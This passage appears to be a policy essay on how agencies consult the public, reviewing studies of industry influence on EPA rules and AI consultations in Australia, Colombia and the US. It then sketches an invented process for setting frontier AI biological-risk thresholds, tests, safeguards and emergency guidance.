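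Before publication, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders per rule. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as letters, calls and meetings, and another 86 that began with the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7, so they had none for many rules.

The comment period was only slightly more balanced. Industry sent 81% of the comments. Public-interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% of them weakened the rule. Unlike in the invented example, the two sides also had different success rates. The EPA rejected about a third of the comments in favor of weakening a rule, but more than half of those in favor of strengthening one.

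The figures on influence are less reliable than the counts of contacts. The EPA's explanations seldom named the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule and public-interest groups for every change that strengthened one. Their coders also disagreed often. On one measure, changes in favour of public-interest groups, the agreement score was 0.36, below the benchmark of 0.75. The researchers also could not measure what the early contacts achieved, because they had no earlier text to compare with the proposal.

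Environmental groups seldom changed what these rules required, but they helped to decide when companies would face them, an influence that a comparison of texts would miss. The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and the researchers believed that public-interest groups had brought most or all of the lawsuits.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as the business share of the comments rose. The sample covered four agencies, so the result is less likely to reflect one agency's practices. But the study concerns only the comment period, so it would miss any influence companies had already had on the proposed rules.

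Rules can also change after comments close, when the White House budget office reviews them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the texts before and after review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Software finds altered wording quickly, but a person still has to judge whether it matters. Anyone who compares only the published draft with the final rule may credit public comments with changes that came from the White House.

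A law professor's essay, *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015), describes such studies as uncovering a high degree of bias towards regulated firms. That claim is stronger than the evidence for individual changes supports. Companies may win more often partly because they know more about the equipment, and a rule that no factory can follow needs changing no matter who points out the problem. Yackee herself distinguishes influence from capture. Her study of 36 transport rules found that business influenced some of them without dominating them, perhaps because state and local governments gave officials a second source of information.

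Other research is more encouraging for public-interest groups, though less direct. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A patients' group might do better to write jointly with a nurses' union and a hospital association than alone. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit advocacy groups, rather than businesses, with significant policy changes. But historians tend to write about large reforms, and a group that can help win a new statute may still have no staff to review a test protocol.

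Mass campaigns seem to help less. Judge-Lord's chapter *Policy Influence* found little evidence that they directly increase a coalition's success. Coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. An earlier study of 1,049 letter-writing campaigns on 22 EPA rules found that changes to the rules matched detailed comments better than form letters. Judge-Lord objects that treating the two as rivals is misleading, because the same organisation often sends both and uses the form letters to add weight to its lawyers' arguments.

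Agencies accept a fair number of requests even on prominent rules. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time and requests for substantive changes significantly less often, which is a good reason to code the two kinds separately.

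### What this says about guidance

All of these studies concern binding rules. Yackee notes that political scientists know little about guidance, and the lack of records helps explain why. Researchers studying a binding rule can compare the proposed and final texts with the agency's stated reasons, but for guidance they may have only the final text.

The early contacts that Wagner and colleagues counted are probably the best indication of what happens with guidance. When an agency writes guidance without a comment period, the whole process resembles the months before a rule is proposed, when industry had over a hundred times as many informal contacts with the EPA as public-interest groups did. But the EPA needed factory data to write these rules, so the ratio could be quite different for another subject. The researchers also warned that their records would miss changes the agency made to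 guidance after a rule was final, for example to settle a lawsuit.

Yackee and Yackee's finding applies only to guidance that is opened for comment. Even then, an agency that does not expect a lawsuit has less reason to respond to comments, so businesses might have less influence through comments and more through private calls. Haeder and Yackee studied one stage of White House review, which much guidance never reaches. Judge-Lord's results are less relevant to technical drafts on frontier AI because those drafts have attracted few mass campaigns.

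Attention from elected politicians could also make a difference. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that congressional attention constrained the influence of interest groups. This constraint is probably weaker for guidance documents, which legislators seldom follow closely. But newspapers write about frontier AI far more than about boat factories. Only 12 of the 90 air pollution rules received major newspaper coverage, and public-interest groups sent an average of almost ten comments on those, compared with just over one on the others. However, most of the articles appeared after comments had closed, so the coverage cannot have caused much of the difference.

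### Three governments ask the public about AI

There is little comparable research on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared a Colombian consultation on a national AI plan, an Australian one on a discussion paper about responsible AI, and a US one on the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
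| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those published) | Academia (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) |
| What the government did next | Published an interim response in January 2024 | Published the final roadmap on 12 February, with no changes marked | Published a report in July 2024 without showing how comments had affected it |

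Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was really responsive. Their evidence is strongest for Colombia, where officials published the final text six days after comments closed and kept the structure and content of the draft. Six days is enough to read 73 responses, but it leaves hardly any time to argue about them and redraft. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but it did not identify any changes.

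The verdict seems too harsh on Australia. Its interim response set out what people had said and what the government would do about it, including setting up a temporary expert group to help design AI safeguards. The government may have wanted such a group anyway, so the match between comments and action doesn't show that the comments had an effect, but the response gave readers something to check. For the United States, the evidence shows that officials failed to explain what they did with the comments. It doesn't show whether they ignored them, because Aaronson and Moreno did not trace individual requests into the final texts.

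They also criticise the low turnout, which was less than 1% of each population. Share of the population is a poor test, because 1% of Americans would mean more than three million responses about model weights. It is more worrying that only three civil society organisations responded in Colombia, and that the American notice contained 52 sub-questions, most of which respondents left unanswered.

### Judging a process from public documents

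An outsider who cannot interview anyone can still learn a good deal from five signs.

| Sign | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A published comment file | Whether the number of files matches the number of comments the agency claims, and whether it explains any gap | It shows who wrote, not whose letter officials used |
| A table of responses | Whether the reasons for five refused requests answer the arguments people made | Officials can replace a difficult request with a milder summary |
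| A log of meetings | Names, dates and subjects, including meetings before the first draft | Calls and emails may be missing |
| Changes marked between drafts | Whether duties and thresholds changed, or only wording | The agency may have made the first draft too strict on purpose |
| Dates that leave time for revision | The gap between the end of comments and the final text | A long gap may only mean that the document sat on someone's desk |

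Australia would do fairly well on this list. It published most of the comments it received, explained that the others were confidential, and took more than five months to respond. But it released no details of who had attended its roundtables and town hall, so outsiders couldn't compare what those participants wanted with what the government decided.

Some of these records are easier to replace than others. Anyone can compare two drafts with a word processor, and many organisations post their own letters. But outsiders can't reconstruct a private meeting or an official's reason for refusing a request. Someone who can persuade an agency to provide only one or two of these records should therefore ask for the meeting log and the table of responses, preferably before drafting starts, so that officials can record meetings and reasons as they happen.

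## Choosing mechanisms for a frontier AI safety standard

The agency has to decide what kind of participation to run before it can use a meeting log and a table of responses to show whether that participation made a difference. Several features of frontier AI affect this choice.

A frontier AI safety standard would regulate few developers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises Anthropic's proposals for a federal law, which would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials can learn what such companies think with a few phone calls, so they need a formal process mainly to hear from everyone else.

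Frontier AI companies hold most of the expertise. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Drafters need to question the people who run these tests, which they can't do just by reading written comments.

The harms from frontier AI could fall on anyone, so no organisation can accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Some of the evidence could help an attacker, so the agency has to vet the people who see it, which is much easier with ten people than with a thousand. The models also change quickly.

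### Sixty days against seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the index in turn, for a median of 49 days each. NIST often allows 60 days for public comment, which is 11 days longer than the median. Only four of the 17 models had led for more than 60 days when the count ended. At this pace, the lead would change about five times during the eight months that a quick binding rule takes.

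These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and the index measures general ability rather than skill in biology. A test that worked on last month's model will also usually work on a slightly better one.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is more worrying. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the same index, according to Epoch AI. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. An agency that takes eight months to say when safeguards should apply may finish after a comparable model is freely available.

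Both intervals are reasons to revise test methods quickly. A biology quiz is useless for comparing models once they all get full marks. Developers also keep adding software that lets a model plan and use other tools, which can make the system much more capable than the model alone, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains.

The acceptable level of risk doesn't go out of date as tests do, because it depends on what people are willing to bear and what they get in return. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper traces that figure to a 1988 document, and aircraft have changed a great deal since then. If officials revised the acceptable risk as often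 as the tests, it would probably drift towards whatever risk the newest models already pose. They should reopen it every few years or after a serious incident, but not just because a new model tops a leaderboard.

### The mechanisms side by side

The ratings below are judgements, and a well-run version of any mechanism will do better than a careless one.

| Mechanism | Speed | Technical depth | Breadth of public | Handling of secrets | Resistance to capture | Cost |
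|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on drafts | Fast: one to three months with answers | Medium: experts spot errors, but nobody can question them | Medium: anyone may write, but mostly organised groups do | Poor: commenters see only the public text | Weak: companies send most of the letters | Low: mainly staff time |
| Joint drafting | Medium: the EU code took over nine months | High: drafters can question developers | Narrow: organisations and experts | Medium: a small group can be vetted, a plenary can't | Weak if companies get private sessions | Medium: chairs, meetings and summaries |
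| Standards bodies | Slow: often 18 to 36 months | High for settled methods, low for new ones | Narrow: joining takes money and many hours | Medium: drafts are closed, but members aren't vetted | Weak to medium: balance rules help a little | Low for the agency, high for participants |
| Advisory committees | Medium: slow to appoint, then quick to consult | High if the members are specialists | Narrow: appointees only | Good: members can be vetted and some meetings closed | Medium: depends on who appoints them | Medium: about $405,000 a year in 2014 |
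| Negotiated rulemaking | Slow: nearly three years at the EPA | Medium: parties know what is practical | Narrow: normally 25 seats at most | Medium: few people, but open meetings | Weak: developers lose little if talks fail | High: months of work for every party |
| Funded representation | Little delay if arranged early | Medium: groups can hire experts | Medium: reaches patients and workers through their groups | Medium: a group's expert can seek clearance | Good if a separate body awards the money | Medium: about $290,000 for four groups |
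| Citizens' panels | Medium: about four months | Low: members start as beginners | Good: a cross-section, though a small one | Poor: vetting would spoil the random choice | Good: hard to lobby, but a briefing can be slanted | Medium: perhaps $200,000 |

None of these mechanisms combines technical depth with broad public participation, which is the main reason to divide a standard into parts instead of looking for one best method for the whole standard. Funded representation is the easiest to combine with another mechanism because it brings new people into a comment round or drafting group the agency is already running.

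### An invented example: help with biological weapons

The agency and numbers in this example are invented. A statute requires extra safeguards for any model that gives "serious help" towards a biological weapon, and the agency must issue guidance on what "serious help" means.

Developers' own thresholds are qualitative and don't settle the question. Anthropic's applies to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance for novices, and Google DeepMind's to added harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's threshold.

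The agency divides the task as follows.

| Part | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable level of risk | Citizens' panel, then open comment | Experts have no special authority over how much danger people should bear |
| Test methods | Joint drafting by a small, partly vetted group, then a short comment period | The work needs biologists and developers' testers |
| Safeguards | Joint drafting with funded groups, then open comment | Developers know what is feasible; others know what failures and restrictions would cost |
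| What is published | Independent reviewer, then open comment on the public text | The drafters have an interest in hiding awkward decisions |

### Setting the level of risk

Developers seem to have done little to find out what the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for public consultation in one company's framework and found no evidence of it. The invented agency therefore asks its panel of 40 what yearly chance of a pandemic it would tolerate from a model's help. Specialists give the members a simple formula:

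*added yearly risk = people who seriously attempt the step × uplift × chance that a success causes a pandemic*

The panel settles on 1 in 40,000 a year. That corresponds to an uplift of 5 percentage points if, as in the earlier hypothetical trial, 50 people a year attempt the step and each success has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

This number depends heavily on how many people attempt the step. If 500 people try instead of 50, the same tolerance allows an uplift of only half a point. Anterola and colleagues, who also multiply attempts, success and harm, found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a defensible number. The agency should call its limit provisional and publish the formula with it, so that people can see which estimate to challenge. They couldn't do that if the limit were defined by a word like "meaningful".

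The panel also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when test results are inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. A trial that small could easily miss an uplift of 5 points. A developer would need roughly 330 volunteers in each group to narrow the margin of error to about 5 points either way.

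In the example, most panel members want safeguards unless the developer can show that the uplift is below 5 points. Even with 330 volunteers in each group, a developer could show this only if it measured an uplift close to zero, so many capable models would get the safeguards by default. Members should know that before they vote. OpenAI took a similar approach when it treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biology without definitive evidence that it had.

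The panel's question should also cover the baseline, though it sounds technical. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Other comparisons use a company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can let the total risk rise unnoticed. For example, if each year's model raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the previous model's, no model crosses a 5-point limit, but after four years the rate has risen by 12 points. The agency fixes its baseline at the tools available in a named year.

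The panel only advises, so the head of the agency chooses the level and explains to the legislature any departure from the panel's choice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise recommends that a government accountable to Parliament decide which risks British society should accept.

### Tests, safeguards and publication

The group drafting the test methods includes ten outside specialists, officials, and testers from the developers. Security clearance can take months, so the agency recruits some members who already have it and lets the others work on the public text.

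The group's first problem is that existing tests cover only part of the route to a weapon. Anterola and colleagues divide that route into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Most tests cover the early planning and some of the laboratory work. There is no agreed way to test AI help with formulating or spreading an agent, where the consequences could be worst. A developer could therefore report excellent results because it had tested only the easy stages.

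The group should therefore require a result for every stage, or a statement that no good test exists. Developers should test a model with the tools users can connect to it. They should also test the version they give vetted customers, which may have fewer restrictions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that such "trusted access" programmes get less consistent attention than ordinary releases.

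For safeguards, the agency brings together developers, companies that make synthetic DNA, hospital emergency planners and four funded public-interest groups. They must agree on what happens when a model crosses the limit, which GovAI calls mapping thresholds to named responses. A cybersecurity case from April 2026 shows why this matters. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, crossed the company's threshold and got extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but no formal threshold applied to it. Anthropic had put off setting a cyberattack threshold in an earlier version of its framework, and then dropped the category.

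In the example, crossing the 5-point limit means the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants detailed help in certain areas of biology, monitor that use, and strengthen the protection of the model's weights. A patients' group asks for an exception for hospital laboratories because a doctor investigating an outbreak can't wait a week for approval. The developers then say whether they can check hospital accounts quickly enough.

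An independent reviewer checks every passage that officials want to withhold. The laboratory steps for the tests stay secret. The public text includes the limit, the baseline, the number of volunteers and the result for each model, in the same format for every developer so that readers can compare them.

### Thirty weeks

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agency publishes its questions and a calendar, opens a meeting log and invites groups to apply for funding |
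| 1–12 | Organisers recruit the panel; people who want strict limits and people who want loose ones check the briefing |
| 2–9 | The test group writes its first draft |
| 6–17 | The safeguards group meets every three weeks |
| 10–12 | Anyone can comment on the test methods for 21 days |
| 13–15 | The test group answers comments and revises |
| 13–17 | The panel meets for four days; a survey asks 1,000 people the same main questions |
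| 16 | The agency issues the test methods, and developers start using them |
| 18 | The panel publishes its recommendations; the reviewer checks the passages that officials want to withhold |
| 19–25 | Anyone can comment for 45 days on the level, the safeguards and the public text |
| 26–29 | The agency revises the draft and answers each main request |
| 30 | The full guidance takes effect, with an expiry date two years later |

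After that, the test group can change a method in four weeks: one to publish the change, two for comments and one to decide. Four weeks is less than the median time a model leads Epoch's index. The level stays fixed until the guidance expires, unless a serious incident reopens it. Since guidance has no legal force, the agency should also propose the level as a binding rule, using the panel's report and the comments it already has.

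The hours and rates in the budget are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for panel members | 40 people × 4 days × $200 | $32,000 |
| Recruitment, facilitators, travel and briefing | Estimate | $168,000 |
| Survey | 1,000 people × $40 | $40,000 |
| Outside specialists in the test group | 10 people × 80 hours × $250 | $200,000 |
| Four funded groups | 4 × (100 expert hours × $250 + 60 staff hours × $100) | $124,000 |
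| Independent reviewer and technical adviser | 200 hours × $250 | $50,000 |
| Agency staff | 5 people × 30 weeks × 40 hours × $100 | $600,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $121,400 |
| **Total** | | **$1,335,400** |

Split among five developers, this comes to about $267,000 each, or 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. That doesn't include the cost of the trials, which the developers would also pay.

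### When the danger can't wait

Suppose two months after the guidance takes effect, a government tester finds that a newly released model, connected to a common laboratory tool, enables novices to complete a step that the guidance treats as low-risk. The agency can't take even four weeks to revise the guidance.

In an emergency, American agencies can issue an interim final rule, which is binding at once, and invite comments afterwards. In *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Administrative Conference encouraged agencies to use such rules, among other methods, when they have good cause to skip the usual comment period. When the closure of sterilisation plants threatened supplies of medical devices, the FDA used a similar power to issue guidance immediately and kept it open to comment.

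RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the medical-imaging trade group MITA asked the FDA to explain when and how it would consider comments on guidance already in force. Unless the agency explains this, commenting after guidance takes effect may be a waste of time.

The invented agency commits to issuing emergency guidance within five days. An official outside the drafting team must first confirm the specific finding in writing. The agency accepts comments for 30 days from the day of issue and answers them within another 30. The guidance expires 120 days after issue unless the agency has replaced it with a version that takes account of the comments. Emergency guidance can add a test or tighten a safeguard, but it can't raise the tolerable level of risk.

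An overworked agency might miss the expiry date while the danger remains. A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension of 60 days, with reasons sent to the legislature, because unlimited extensions would give the agency little reason to finish.

### Is this too slow for the danger?

At Epoch's median, the leader changes about four times in thirty weeks, which is also long enough for open-weight models to catch up with the closed model that worried the agency in week 1. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If the guidance applied only at public release, even a fast agency could be too late. The test group should therefore require a first round of tests before employees start using a model widely.

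But leaving out the public would save less time than it seems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies write hazard levels and safeguards for AI, with six months allowed for the levels. That is four weeks less than the timetable above, although the proposal covers cyberattacks and loss of control as well as weapons. In the example, dropping the panel might save only six weeks, because the safeguards group would still need time to draft. With or without the panel, the test methods would be in use from week 16 and the emergency route would be available from the start.

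The objection still holds for the first dangerous model. If that model appears in week 3, the agency will have to act on its own estimate of the tolerable risk and ask the panel afterwards.

### Do developers still hold the decisive information?

A panel can choose a level of risk without seeing a developer's files, but nobody can tell whether a model exceeds that level without test results from the model. In the example, the developers run the trials, and public participation alone can't prevent them from recruiting weak volunteers, giving them too little time or stopping when the numbers look good.

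The panel's burden-of-proof rule helps, because a developer that withholds data is subject to the safeguards by default. The standard format also makes an unusually small or short trial easier to spot. But someone other than the developer needs access to the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the UK's testers access to new models before release.

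Statutes could provide that access in different ways. Anthropic's draft bill would require periodic reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. CNA reports that developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition helps, but if developers choose the evaluators, a strict one may not be hired again. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead put independent examiners inside the companies, as in large banks and nuclear plants. These examiners would be better placed to notice a trial the company never reported, though they might come to share the company's view.

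Without one of these powers, the objection remains largely valid, because the public would have set the limit but would have to rely on the developer to say whether a model exceeds it.

### When a simpler process is better

The full process makes sense only when the acceptable level of risk is still undecided. If the legislature has already set it, or a panel considered the same question last year, the agency should skip the panel and work on the tests and safeguards. It should also skip the panel if officials have already made up their minds, because asking 40 people to give up four days when they can't affect the decision would do more harm than not asking them.

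A small correction to a test takes even less time and work. An official can draft it in two weeks, take comments for three weeks and answer them in two. That adds up to seven weeks, which matches Epoch's median, and the same staff can do it alongside their other work.

A small agency without $1.3 million or five people to spare could publish the proposed limit with a one-page explanation, allow 45 days for comments, pay two outside groups to respond and phone ten others. This would cost perhaps $100,000, including staff time, but the agency would learn much less about what the general public would accept. It should then set an early expiry date for the limit, so that it can consult the public more thoroughly in a later round.
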